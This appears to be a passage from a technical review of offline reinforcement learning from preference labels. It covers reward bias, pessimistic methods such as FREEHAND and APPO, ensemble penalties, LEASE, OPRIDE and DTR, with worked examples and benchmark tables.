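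Among the policies that keep the hopper upright, the reward influences which one the agent learns. The true reward is 1 for every step upright plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. On hopper-medium-replay, PSPI with the reversed reward kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps of every test but scored only 31.0, about what it would score by standing still for the whole episode. The agent seems to have learned the slowest way to stay upright. The hopper-medium recordings come from one policy that hops forward and probably contain no examples of standing still, so the agent had to keep hopping and scored 89.4.

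### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a grid that contains a key and lava. Touching the key gives a reward of 1 and touching the lava gives −1. Each recording ends when the agent touches the lava or reaches a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Plain imitation fails on these recordings, but a pessimistic algorithm learns the same policy with each of the three wrong rewards, and that policy reaches the key.

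For example, suppose one recorded run touches the lava on its 4th step and ends, a second wanders until a time limit of 20 steps, and a third touches the key on its 6th step and stays there. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards are at least −1 per step, so the lowest possible value is −10. The algorithm assumes this value for whatever follows the end of a recording. It treats time as part of the state, so the wandering run can't continue by going in circles.

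| Run | True reward | Zero | Random, on average | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava on step 4 | −7.29 | −6.56 | −4.84 | −5.83 |
| Wandering for 20 steps | −1.22 | −1.22 | 3.18 | −1.22 |
| Key on step 6 | 0.59 | 0 | 5.00 | −0.59 |

The key ranks first and the lava last under every reward. Under the reversed reward, for example, the lava gives $0.9^3 = 0.73$, but the assumed value after the run ends subtracts $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.56$. The key subtracts only $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and the run never ends.

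This depends on how the data represent the end of a run. If the operators stop recording at the key and don't mark it as a place where the agent can stay, the key run has a value of $0.59 - 0.9^6 \times 10 = -4.72$ even under the true reward, so the agent wanders instead.

Deleting the hopper's falls had a similar purpose. If falls remain in the data, an agent can fall without leaving the data's support. A negative reward at every step can then favor falling, as with the walking robot whose learned reward was −0.1 per step. Without those transitions, falling takes the agent outside the data, so pessimism discourages it.

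Li and colleagues also found robustness to wrong rewards in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one. But they had changed the environment so that an episode ended with a marker when the arm reached its goal. They note that the original version runs every episode for 500 steps and so generally lacks the positive bias.

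### When the data offer too many choices, or the wrong ones

With broad data, a learner can choose among more policies that stay within the data's support. The best available policy can be better as a result, but the learner's choice also depends more on the reward. Li and colleagues warn that a diverse dataset can therefore do harm when the reward is poor.

The case for broad coverage comes from settings where the reward is unbiased. The factory schedulers that learned best from random schedules had an exact reward at every step, and the coverage theorems assume that labels follow the true reward. When the reward is biased, more varied data gives the learner more opportunities to choose a policy that scores well under that reward without being good.

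The survival instinct also does not prevent bad stitching, since the stitched route in the four-path example never leaves the data. A dataset with a strong positive bias avoids the problem only if it has no bad stitched paths or those paths eventually lead outside the data.

Data bias can also favour behaviour the user doesn't want. Li and colleagues caution that even the right reward may then fail to produce the right behaviour, as in the example of the unmarked key. They add that offline learning may reproduce social biases in its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward won't easily correct them. For example, if a medical dataset contains only one treatment for some group of patients, a strongly pessimistic learner would keep choosing that treatment for them whatever the reward.

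The same mechanism can be useful when the data exclude dangerous behaviour. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe transition from 16 datasets of simulated navigation tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 datasets, compared with 7 for the best specialised method on each dataset. It exceeded the limit several times over on tasks that involved moving in circles, so removing unsafe data did not guarantee safe behaviour.

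### What a locomotion score can show

A high score on a locomotion task does not by itself show that a method corrected reward bias, because its policy learner may have done well despite an inaccurate reward. This applies to the locomotion results of Tu and colleagues, especially because their method builds on the Decision Transformer, which was largely insensitive to the reward in several of these tests.

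Comparisons between methods give more information, but the policy learner can confound them too. In the tests with randomly flipped labels, the competing methods did worse than SARA, which suggests that the reward mattered on those datasets, at least for the competitors' policy learners. To attribute the difference to SARA's reward, a test would have to give SARA's policy learner a zero reward and show that it fails.

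Locomotion tasks are also poorly suited to studying a bias toward speed. The halfcheetah's true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. An annotator who overrates speed would still agree with that reward on most pairs, so a method could score well without correcting the bias.

### Controls for an informative test

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards alongside the true one. For preference-based methods, the comparison should use the same policy learner, the same treatment of episode endings and the same effort at tuning. If $B$ is the best score with a trivial reward, $T$ the score with the true reward and $S$ the score with the learned reward, a useful measure is

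$$\frac{S-B}{T-B}.$$

On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC has $T = 91.5$ and $B = 46.4$, so a learned reward that scores 80 closes about 75% of the gap between $B$ and $T$. The Decision Transformer has $T = 78.8$ and $B = 81.1$ on the same data, which leaves no gap to close. So whether a dataset can test a reward also depends on the policy learner. The gap should also be large compared with the variation between training runs.

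The recordings should contain several kinds of behaviour that differ in true return but all keep the learner within the data. Random exploration and recordings made for other tasks can provide this variety. If every run has the same length, the learner also can't use early endings as a substitute for the reward.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets because of these problems with D4RL. For their main tests, they recorded agents during online training on Meta-World tasks. With IQL and 500 scripted comparisons, the standard reward model gave these success rates:

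| Task | True reward | Standard reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 93% | 10% |
| Pressing a button from above | 88% | 10% |
| Sweeping an object | 98% | 80% |
| Opening a drawer | 100% | 98% |

A better reward can improve performance substantially on the first two tasks, but hardly at all on the drawer task. On the earlier box-closing data from Li and colleagues, IQL succeeded 58% of the time with the true reward and 54% with a zero reward. Whether a task is useful for comparing rewards therefore depends partly on the dataset.

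Choi and colleagues' method, LiRE, places each new segment in a ranked list by comparing it with those already there. It then trains on every pair that the ranking implies, about 11 for each comparison. It also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the summed rewards themselves, kept positive. LiRE closed the box 52% of the time with 500 comparisons and 89% with 1,000. On a harder button task it succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the true reward, so the true-reward score is not an upper limit.

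Choi and colleagues also reversed labels at random, at rates of up to 30%. On a lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% of labels reversed did better than a standard reward model that used the same modified formula and had no labels reversed. The error rate in this test is known, but the errors don't systematically favor any kind of behavior. If all annotators favored speed, their answers could form a perfectly consistent ranking, and LiRE would learn the wrong order from it.

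A test of label bias also needs errors with a known direction. An experimenter could reuse the earlier formula for annotators who like speed and raise the weight on speed from zero. The favoured feature should conflict with the true return on many pairs, as speed does in a task that requires careful placement. A second set of labels, with the same number reversed at random, would separate the effect of the errors' direction from that of their number.

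An experimenter could test stitching by adding a known amount to the learned reward at a step that several recordings can reach and subtracting it elsewhere in the same recording. The recording's total would stay correct, but a stitched path could include the addition without the subtraction. Repeating the test with the addition at a step that no other recording can reach would show how much of the harm comes from stitching. In both tests, comparing the final policy's return under the learned reward with its true return would show whether the method avoided the overestimate or merely scored well despite it.

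## Pessimism about the learned reward

In the four-path example, both steps of the bad stitch occur in the data, so penalties on unrecorded actions do not lower its inflated reward. To address this, a learner can also be pessimistic about the reward itself, valuing a policy by the least favourable reward consistent with the labels.

### Uncertain actions, transitions and rewards

| Uncertain element | Example | Pessimistic response |
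|---|---|---|
| Action | A diagonal push that no run contains | Lower the value of unrecorded actions |
| Transition | A short hop between two positions that may have a wall between them | Lower the value of moves whose outcome is in doubt |
| Reward | A recorded step that several different rewards would fit | Lower the value of steps whose reward the labels don't settle |

Pessimism about rewards matters little in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, because the dataset contains the reward of every recorded step. With preference labels, a step can be common in the offline dataset and still have a very uncertain reward. A thousand more recordings of the move from $s_4$ to $s_5$ would make CQL penalise it less, but would give no information about its reward unless an annotator compared some of them.

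### Choosing a policy by its worst case

FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, puts reward pessimism in its purest form. It first fits a reward $\hat r$ to the labels in the usual way. It then keeps every reward that explains the labels nearly as well:

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \left\{ r : \sum_n \log P_r(o^n) \ge \sum_n \log P_{\hat r}(o^n) - \zeta \right\}.$$

Here $P_r(o^n)$ is the probability that reward $r$ gives to the $n$-th label, and the slack $\zeta$ sets how much worse than the best fit a reward may be. Finally, the algorithm chooses the policy with the best worst case:

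$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(D)} \left( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{ref}}[r(\tau)] \right).$$

$J(\pi;r)$ is the policy's expected return under $r$, and $\mu_{ref}$ is a reference distribution over trajectories, normally the recorded behaviour. The quantity in brackets is the policy's advantage over the reference.

In the four-path example, the total loss on the four labels is 0.69 for the true reward and 0.43 for the learned reward. With $\zeta = 0.5$, the set contains both. Suppose that these are the only two candidates, that the robot starts at $s_1$ and $s_2$ equally often, and that the reference is the average of the four recordings. From $s_2$, the robot does best to follow C under either reward, so the only remaining choice is whether to go through $s_3$ or $s_4$ from $s_1$.

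| | Reference | Through $s_3$ | Advantage | Through $s_4$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.25 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| Learned reward | 2.75 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 5.0 | 2.25 |
| Worst case | | | 1.25 | | 0.75 |

A learner that uses the best-fit reward picks the route through $s_4$, because 2.25 exceeds 1.75. FREEHAND correctly picks the route through $s_3$ without identifying the true reward, because that route has nearly the same value under both rewards.

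More labels shrink the set. Each further comparison of A with D increases the log-likelihood of the true reward relative to the learned one by about 0.27 on average, so after 20 of them the gap is about 5.5 and the learned reward leaves the set.

The subtraction matters because adding 10 to every return under the true reward would not change its fit to the labels. Without a reference, the route through $s_3$ would then be worth 14.5 under the true reward and 4.5 under the learned one, and the route through $s_4$ would be worth 14 and 5. Both worst cases would come from the learned reward, so the true reward would not affect the choice, and the learner would pick $s_4$ again. Subtracting the reference prevents this by cancelling the added constant.

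The reference policy can also guarantee a minimum level of performance. A policy has zero advantage over itself under every reward, so if the learner can choose the reference policy, the chosen policy's worst-case advantage can't be negative. If the recorded behaviour is the reference and the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the recorded behaviour. Zhan and colleagues recommend the recorded behaviour as the reference for this reason.

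Finding the worst reward in the set takes a few lines of arithmetic when there are only two candidates. When the reward is a neural network, the set contains infinitely many combinations of weights, and the search becomes a hard optimisation problem that the learner must solve again for every policy it considers. A second version of FREEHAND, for learners that don't know how the environment responds to actions, must also search for the worst plausible transition model.

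Zhan and colleagues suggest turning the constraint into a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \min_r\; J(\pi;r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{ref}}[r(\tau)] - \beta \sum_n \log P_r(o^n).$$

A larger $\beta$ ties the reward more closely to the labels. An algorithm can then alternate between small steps that improve the policy and small steps that make the reward less favorable to it. But to estimate the effect of a policy change, the algorithm must sample trajectories from the policy, which requires a simulator or a learned model of the environment.

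### A game between policy and reward

Kang and Oh designed APPO to keep the worst-case idea while avoiding both the confidence set and the sampled trajectories. They describe learning as a game in which one player picks a policy and the other responds with a reward:

$$r^\pi \in \arg\min_r \left( V_r^\pi - V_r^\mu + \lambda\, \mathcal{E}(r;\hat r) \right).$$

$V_r^\pi$ and $V_r^\mu$ are the values of the policy and of the recorded behaviour under $r$. The first player wants the policy whose advantage $V_{r^\pi}^\pi - V_{r^\pi}^\mu$ is largest once the second has responded. The trajectory-pair loss $\mathcal{E}$ holds the second player back:

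$$\mathcal{E}(r;\hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\left| \{r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\} - \{\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\} \right|.$$

This term measures how far $r$'s comparisons of recorded trajectories depart from those of the fitted reward. It needs no labels, so APPO can compute it on the whole offline dataset. A constant added to every return cancels here too.

The outcome depends on $\lambda$. In the four-path example, the true and learned rewards disagree only about D, by 2 units, and three in eight random pairs contain D exactly once. Switching from the learned to the true reward therefore raises the second player's penalty by $0.75\lambda$. Against the route through $s_4$, the switch lowers the advantage by 1.5, so the second player switches if $\lambda$ is below 2. Against the route through $s_3$, it lowers the advantage by only 0.5, so the second player switches only if $\lambda$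 is below about 0.67. With $\lambda = 1$, the routes through $s_4$ and $s_3$ have advantages of 0.75 and 1.75, and the game selects $s_3$. With $\lambda = 3$, the second player keeps the learned reward against both routes, and the game selects the bad stitch.

Kang and Oh's guarantee requires $\lambda$ to exceed the best policy's trajectory concentrability, which is 2 in this dataset. The guarantee limits the loss to an amount that shrinks as labels and recordings accumulate, so it doesn't rule out a bad stitch when labels are scarce.

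To do without sampled trajectories, APPO's second player adjusts an action-value function $f$ instead of a reward. Any such function implies a reward for each step, namely $f(s,a)$ minus the expected value of $f$ at the next state under the current policy. A standard identity then expresses the policy's advantage as the sum over steps of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[ f(s,\pi(s)) - f(s,a) \right],$$

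which compares the policy's action with the recorded one at recorded states. Each round has two updates. The first finds the $f$ that makes this advantage plus $\lambda\mathcal{E}$ as small as possible, using a transition model fitted to the recordings. The second makes actions with high values more likely,

$$\pi^{t+1}(a|s) \propto \pi^t(a|s)\exp(\eta f^t(s,a)),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The final policy is an average over the rounds. The number of labels this needs grows at the same rate as for FREEHAND, but the number of unlabelled trajectories grows faster. Halving the permitted loss takes up to 16 times as many, compared with four times for FREEHAND.

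The version for neural networks replaces the transition model with the recorded next state and weights the advantage term by $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ now means more pessimism. That term has the same form as CQL's penalty, so the practical algorithm is partly pessimistic about actions. Unlike CQL, it requires the values to agree with the learned reward only on the differences between whole segments, not at every step.

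Kang and Oh tested APPO on the Meta-World recordings that Choi and colleagues collected, where a trivial reward is not enough. A script labelled the pairs using the true reward. The table gives success rates in per cent with 500 labels. IQL and APPO used the same type of reward model, except in the first column, where IQL used the true reward.

| Task | IQL, true reward | IQL, learned reward | APPO |
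|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button from above | 88.3 | 10.1 | 53.5 |
| The same, behind a wall | 56.3 | 0.3 | 64.3 |
| Turning a dial | 75.4 | 61.4 | 81.0 |
| Closing a box | 93.4 | 29.1 | 18.2 |
| Sweeping an object | 98.3 | 87.0 | 26.8 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 86.1 | 49.2 | 53.9 |

APPO scored better in 8 of 16 comparisons, including the runs with 1,000 labels. Its large gains on the button tasks show that a policy learner can do well with a reward on which IQL fails. But doubling the labels lowered its success at sweeping to 17.4%, while IQL stayed at about 87%. The results also don't isolate the effect of pessimism about rewards, because APPO replaces the entire policy learner. On two tasks it beat IQL with the true reward, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to reward errors. Running APPO with the true reward would show how much of the advantage remains without those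 errors.

### Subtracting the disagreement of an ensemble

A cheaper approximation trains several reward networks and distrusts them where they disagree. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Efficient Two-Phase Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning from Preference Feedback*, describe a typical version. It splits the preference dataset into $K$ parts, fits a reward to each, and gives the policy learner

$$\bar r(s,a) - \alpha\,\text{Var}\{\hat r_1(s,a),\ldots,\hat r_K(s,a)\},$$

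where $\bar r$ is the average prediction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three networks fit the labels in the four-path example but divide C's return of 5 differently, as $3+2$, $2+3$ and $1+4$. They can disagree because the labels don't determine how to divide the credit within C. On average they give the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ a reward of 3, with a variance of about 0.67. The stitched path then has an estimated return of $1 + 3 = 4$, the same as A. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty lowers this estimate to 3.33, so the learner chooses A.

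The same penalty undervalues C. All three networks predict a return of 5 for C, but each of its two steps has a variance of 0.67, so the penalised return is only 3.67. FREEHAND would not deduct this, because it applies one candidate reward at a time to the whole trajectory, and each candidate's errors cancel out. Penalising steps separately ignores that an overestimate on one step comes with an underestimate on another.

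An ensemble can also miss an error. If all the networks divided C as $1+4$, their variance would be zero and the stitched path would go unpenalised. Networks with the same architecture, trained on nearly the same labels, may well converge to similar solutions. Unlike FREEHAND, which includes every reward in its class that fits, an ensemble includes only the few that training found.

### Restricting the policy to supported actions

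Xu and Singh also point out that, because comparisons don't determine the reward at each step, the learned reward may be so irregular that the policy learner can't find the best policy for it, with or without the ensemble penalty. Both versions had this problem in their experiments.

The solution is to train a clone policy that imitates the recorded behaviour and to confine the final policy to actions close to the clone's. The learner never considers other actions, which makes its search easier and keeps it from relying on reward estimates that no data supports. On simulated robot tasks, the method found much better policies than the other two-phase methods tested, and always improved on the policy that had collected the data. The setting is easier than a fully offline one because the agent may interact with the environment in the second phase, though without seeing its rewards.

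The restriction addresses errors at unsupported actions. It does not exclude the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$, because a clone trained on the four recordings would take that step about a third of the time. The method can therefore make the optimisation problem easier without being pessimistic about the learned reward for supported actions.

### Zero as a lower bound

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied datasets in which only some recordings come with rewards. They found that giving all unlabelled transitions a reward of zero often works well, without a reward model. If true rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so this method never overestimates the reward of an unlabelled transition. It does underestimate the reward of good unlabelled transitions, but the learner can still use them to find out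 how to reach rewarded states.

This rule needs care when the labels are preferences, because comparisons do not determine the constant that can be added to the reward at every step. Zero is a lower bound only once something else has fixed that constant. If a program rescales the learned rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, an unlabelled step with a reward of zero is about as attractive as a typical labelled one. The rule also depends only on whether a step has a label. Five hundred pairs of 100-step segments cover at most 100,000 steps, or a tenth of a dataset of a million. The rule would set the rewards of the other nine-tenths to zero, even where the model could predict them well, and would not correct overestimates within labelled segments.

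### Generating more labels and keeping the reliable ones

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble to produce more training data for the reward model. It learns a model of the environment from the offline dataset and runs the current policy in it to generate new pairs of segments. Three reward networks, trained on 100 labelled pairs, then predict which segment an annotator would prefer. LEASE keeps a pair only if the networks' average probability for the preferred segment is above 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the standard deviation of their probabilities is below 0.05 or 0.08. Predictions of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 pass. Predictions of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.95 have an average above 0.85, but their standard deviation of about 0.08 fails the 0.05 limit.

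Filtering had a small effect on the labels themselves. On three manipulation datasets, the generated labels were right 87.4% of the time with both filters and 85.4% without them. The final scores varied more:

| Tasks and policy learner | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Hand manipulation, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
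| Hand manipulation, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

With CQL, LEASE almost matched the locomotion results obtained with 20 times as many labels. About 70% of the gain comes from one dataset for the two-legged walker, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 but varied widely across the three training runs. Liu and colleagues also found that cutting the labels from 100 to 20 lowered the locomotion average only from 64.4 to 63.6, which they attribute to the simple rewards of these tasks. Li and colleagues' results suggest another reason, that learning from such datasets hardly requires an informative reward.

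LEASE excludes generated pairs from training when the reward networks are uncertain about them, but it doesn't lower uncertain rewards. If the networks are confident in a wrong label, the pair passes the filter, and training on it makes them more confident in the mistake. For example, if the networks have learned the annotators' bias toward speed, they assign a probability of 0.95 to the wrong preference when one segment is worse by 1 but faster by 5. This is well above the threshold for locomotion tasks, so LEASE adds the wrong label to its data.

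### Discounting the future where values disagree

In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure disagreement between value functions instead of rewards. They train several reward networks and a value function for each. For the state-action pairs in a batch where the estimates of $Q(s,a)$ disagree most, they lower the discount factor in the TD target, for example from 0.99 to 0.7, so that whatever follows an uncertain step counts for less.

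The three networks that divided C's return differently assign values of 3, 4 and 5 to moving from $s_1$ to $s_4$, but all assign 4 to moving to $s_3$. Because their values for the move to $s_4$ differ, the method lowers its discount to 0.7. This reduces the move's value to $1 + 0.7 \times 3 = 3.1$, so the robot goes to $s_3$ and avoids the bad stitch. The method can detect the problem at the junction because values include later rewards, so different estimates of a later reward can produce different values there.

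A lower discount factor leaves the reward of the uncertain step unchanged. If the episode ends on a single step with an inflated reward, the correction can affect only earlier steps. The change is also pessimistic only when future rewards are positive. OPRIDE's theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but in a task with a reward of −1 per step, a future worth −10 would count as −7 instead of −9.9, making the uncertain action look better.

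OPRIDE also chooses which pairs to label. It selects two trajectories for which the value functions disagree most about the difference in value, on the view that a label is wasted if it improves the reward only in places a good policy would avoid. An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks separates this choice from the discount. The comparison method, Provable Data Sharing, penalises uncertain rewards directly. Averaged over the seven tasks, the normalised scores are:

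| Correction | Choice of pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on uncertain rewards | Random | 46.6 |
| Lower discount | Random | 58.1 |
| Lower discount | Disagreement between rewards | 56.8 |
| Lower discount | Disagreement between values | 83.5 |

The baseline, a Preference Transformer reward without any correction, averaged 45.8. The penalty on rewards therefore added almost nothing, while the lower discount added about 12 points and beat the penalty on six of the seven tasks. Choosing better pairs to label added another 25 points, so most of OPRIDE's advantage is unavailable to someone who receives a finished preference dataset. A second comparison in the paper shows a much larger gap between the discount and the penalty, but only the discount was used with the better pairs.

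Yang and colleagues also ran the control that Li and colleagues recommend, training with zero, random and reversed rewards. On a sweeping task, OPRIDE scored 78.5, compared with 29.0 for the best of these. It led by less than five points on three of the seven tasks tested, so those three provide little evidence about the quality of its reward.

### When every network makes the same mistake

Ensembles, LEASE's filter and OPRIDE's discount all treat disagreement as a sign of error. Disagreement arises when the labels are consistent with several rewards, so it measures a lack of data. A bias shared across the labels does not cause disagreement. If the annotators value speed at 0.8 per unit, a step with a true reward of 1 and a speed of 2 has a biased reward of 2.6. With few labels, the networks may scatter widely around 2.6, and a large penalty might happen to bring the estimate near 1. As labels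 accumulate, the networks converge on 2.6 and the penalty disappears. These methods therefore protect least against label bias when the preference dataset is largest.

FREEHAND, APPO and OPAC share a weakness to biased labels that the experiments do not test. The experiments for APPO and for LEASE's manipulation tasks used labels from scripts that follow the true reward. LEASE's locomotion labels came from crowdsourced annotators and may contain a bias, but nobody measured its direction or whether the method reduced it.

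Enlarging the set of plausible rewards could help if the designers knew what kind of bias to expect. If they suspected that annotators favored speed too much, they could take each reward that fits the labels and add versions that subtract between 0 and 1 times the speed. The worst-case value of a fast policy would then fall well below its apparent value. However, knowledge of the bias has to come from outside the labels, and the larger set makes the learner too cautious about speed if the annotators were right to favor it.

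### The cost of too much pessimism

If the learned reward in the four-path example is correct, FREEHAND's choice loses 1 unit on every run that starts at $s_1$, as does the return-conditioned model's. A pessimistic learner accepts this loss to avoid the opposite mistake. Such losses come mostly from rejecting stitched paths, because annotators rarely compare the combinations of steps in them. A robot that could circle a maze only by joining parts of other journeys might never do so if it assumed a low reward for every join.

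Extreme pessimism turns into imitation. If FREEHAND's slack is so large that the labels rule out no reward function, any policy that departs from the reference does worse than the reference under some reward. Only the reference is guaranteed an advantage of zero, so the learner copies the recorded behaviour and the labels have no effect.

Penalizing each step separately can be excessive on long trajectories. If the reward errors at 100 steps are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 1, but subtracting one standard deviation at every step lowers the total by 10. A penalty this large makes sense if the learner chose each step because its estimated reward was the highest of many, since the overestimates then add up too. If there were few alternatives, the penalty may make the learner reject a good policy.

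OPRIDE's results show how narrow the useful range of pessimism can be. On a bin-picking task, lowering the discount to 0.7 gave a score of 93.3, compared with 72.1 at 0.5 and 70.9 at 0.95. Applying the lower discount to 30% of each batch worked best, while 10% and 50% gave 71.4 and 73.2. The three other tasks tested also did best at 0.7 and 30%, though often by smaller margins. Yang and colleagues recommend correcting a larger share of the data on harder tasks, where estimates are noisier. But they needed the true reward to score each policy and compare these settings, so someone with only preference labels can't tune pessimism this way.

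## Keeping the policy close to recorded trajectories with high returns

Pessimistic methods lower the value of steps whose reward is uncertain. A learner can also leave the rewards as they are and limit how freely the policy combines recorded steps. In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization (DTR; Tu et al., AAAI 2025) does this by building on the Decision Transformer, which rarely joins parts of different trajectories. This is a weakness when rewards are accurate, but when they are inaccurate, it makes the policy less likely to build a new path through an overestimated step. Imitation alone would also miss good combinations, so DTR adds a limited amount of TD learning.

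### Imitation first, values later

DTR's policy is a Decision Transformer that reads a stretch of up to 20 recorded steps with their returns-to-go. It predicts the actions $\hat a_i$ and, as an extra training task, the states $\hat s_i$. The imitation loss is

$$L_{DT} = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \left( \|\hat s_i - s_i\|^2 + \|\hat a_i - a_i\|^2 \right).$$

A separate network estimates $Q$, and the policy minimises

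$$L_\pi = L_{DT} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\sum_i Q(s_i,\hat a_i), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta}{\mathbb{E}|Q(s,a)|}.$$

Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the balance between the two terms independent of the reward's scale. The loss resembles that of TD3+BC, but the imitated action depends on the history and the return-to-go, and $\eta$ changes during training. Tu and colleagues increase $\eta$ linearly from zero to a maximum $\eta_{max}$ so that the policy can learn the recorded trajectories with high returns, and the Q-network can learn their values, before those values start to influence the policy. The method reduces to a Decision Transformer when $\eta_{max} = 0$, and the imitation term stops mattering as $\eta_{max}$ grows without limit.

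In the four-path example, TD learning goes wrong at $s_1$ because the move to $s_4$ appears to be worth 5 and the move to $s_3$ only 4. Suppose the robot's action is a single number, with −1 leading to $s_3$ and 1 leading to $s_4$, and the average Q-value is 3. When the requested return is 4, the action to imitate is −1, so switching to 1 adds $2^2 = 4$ to the imitation loss. With $\eta = 2$, the higher Q-value lowers the total loss by only 0.67, so the policy correctly stays with trajectory A.

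Now suppose the two steering actions are −0.2 and 0.2. Switching adds only 0.16, so the bad stitch has the lower loss once $\eta$ exceeds 0.48. If $\eta_{max}$ is 2, that happens about a quarter of the way through training. The imitation term depends on the distance between the two actions, not on the error in the reward, so it gives little protection at junctions where a slight turn leads to a different route. It is also weakest at the end of training, when $\eta$ is largest.

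### Adding up recorded rewards before estimating the rest

The target for $Q(s_i,a_i)$ is

$$\hat r_i + \gamma\,\hat r_{i+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{t-i-1}\,\hat r_{t-1} + \gamma^{t-i}\,\min\{Q_1(s_t,\hat a_t),\; Q_2(s_t,\hat a_t)\},$$

where $t$ is the last step of the stretch. The rewards before $t$ all come from one recording. Only the value of what follows is an estimate, for which DTR takes the lower of two Q-networks.

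Adding up recorded rewards lets errors within a recording offset each other. Trajectory C has learned rewards of 1 and 4 instead of 3 and 2, so a target that includes both steps has the correct total. However, a 20-step stretch contributes at most 19 recorded rewards to a target, while the annotators compared 200-step segments, so an overestimate may be offset only by an underestimate far outside the stretch. Targets for steps near the end of a stretch also include few recorded rewards, so TD learning can still join recordings there.

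The target also uses the policy's action at $s_t$ instead of the action with the highest value. Early in training, this keeps the bad stitch out of the Q-values. When the stretch comes from trajectory B, the return-to-go at $s_4$ is 0, so the policy predicts B's ending at $s_6$, and the move from $s_1$ to $s_4$ gets a value of 1. As $\eta$ grows, the policy may turn towards $s_5$ instead, which would raise the value of the move to 5. Increasing the weight gradually therefore only delays the error. Taking the lower of two Q-networks' estimates doesn't prevent it either, because both networks learn from the same inflated reward.

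### Normalising each reward model

DTR trains three reward models and computes

$$\hat r = \text{Mean}\left(\text{Norm}(\hat r_1), \text{Norm}(\hat r_2), \text{Norm}(\hat r_3)\right).$$

Tu and colleagues found that, before normalisation, the models gave nearly the same reward to very different steps, so the policy learner had little information about which steps were better. Normalising the average of the three models' rewards widens the differences but also magnifies the errors.

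Normalising each model's rewards before averaging them gives the models equal influence. Suppose three models mostly agree on which steps are better, but their rewards have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. At one step, the first two predict an average reward and the third predicts a reward that is 3 too high. The mean of the raw rewards is then 1 above average. This mean has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so normalising after averaging places the step 2.5 standard deviations too high. Normalising each model first places it only about 1 standard deviation too high.

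Neither order helps if all three models overestimate a step equally. Averaging also doesn't penalise disagreement, so the three networks that divided C's return differently would still give the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ an average reward of 3, which is 1 too high.

Using a transformer as the reward model introduced a different error. Tu and colleagues trained one on 200-step segments, then split episodes of up to 1,000 steps into 200-step pieces for it to label. In one hopper episode, the predicted reward repeated every 200 steps for the first 600 steps and changed little when the robot's behaviour changed, so they used ordinary feed-forward networks instead.

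### Five requests and one choice

DTR's policy requires a target return as input. At run time, DTR uses five targets, equal to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the highest learned return in the dataset. The transformer produces an action for each target, and the robot takes the action with the highest Q-value.

A Decision Transformer normally subtracts each reward from its target return as the episode goes on, but here the rewards are missing. Tu and colleagues considered subtracting the learned reward but decided against it, partly because the reward model is unreliable in unfamiliar states. Instead, they subtract an equal share of the initial target at every step. This also prevents inflated rewards from lowering the target too much, which would make the policy imitate runs with low remaining returns. The drawback is that the target doesn't depend on how well the episode is going.

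Choosing actions by Q-value removes some of the protection that imitation provides. In the four-path example, the highest learned return is 5, so the lowest target is 2.5, halfway between the learned returns of A and B. If the network outputs the move to $s_4$ for that target, and the Q-network values the move at 5, the robot takes it even though the other targets lead to $s_3$. More generally, picking the highest of five estimates favours actions whose values are overestimated.

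### Results on fifteen datasets

Tu and colleagues tested DTR on nine locomotion datasets, for the hopper, the halfcheetah and a two-legged walker, and on six datasets for the Adroit hand. The Adroit tasks are to turn a pen, open a door and hammer a nail. Each task has one dataset of 25 human demonstrations and a larger one that includes runs by a policy trained on them. The crowdsourced labels come from *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform and benchmark for learning from human feedback. Each dataset has 2,000 labelled pairs.

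The team also trained two comparison methods on learned rewards. Pb-DT is a Decision Transformer, and Pb-QT uses QT, an existing method that combines a Decision Transformer with Q-values. In the table, "Pb" marks methods that use a learned reward, and FTB (Flow to Better) imitates artificially generated trajectories.

| Method | Locomotion average | Adroit average |
|---|---|---|
| Pb-TD3BC | 51.86 | n/a |
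| Pb-DT | 67.49 | 41.29 |
| Pb-IQL | 73.29 | 38.10 |
| FTB | 77.42 | n/a |
| Pb-QT | 78.32 | 41.10 |
| DTR | 82.88 | 49.11 |

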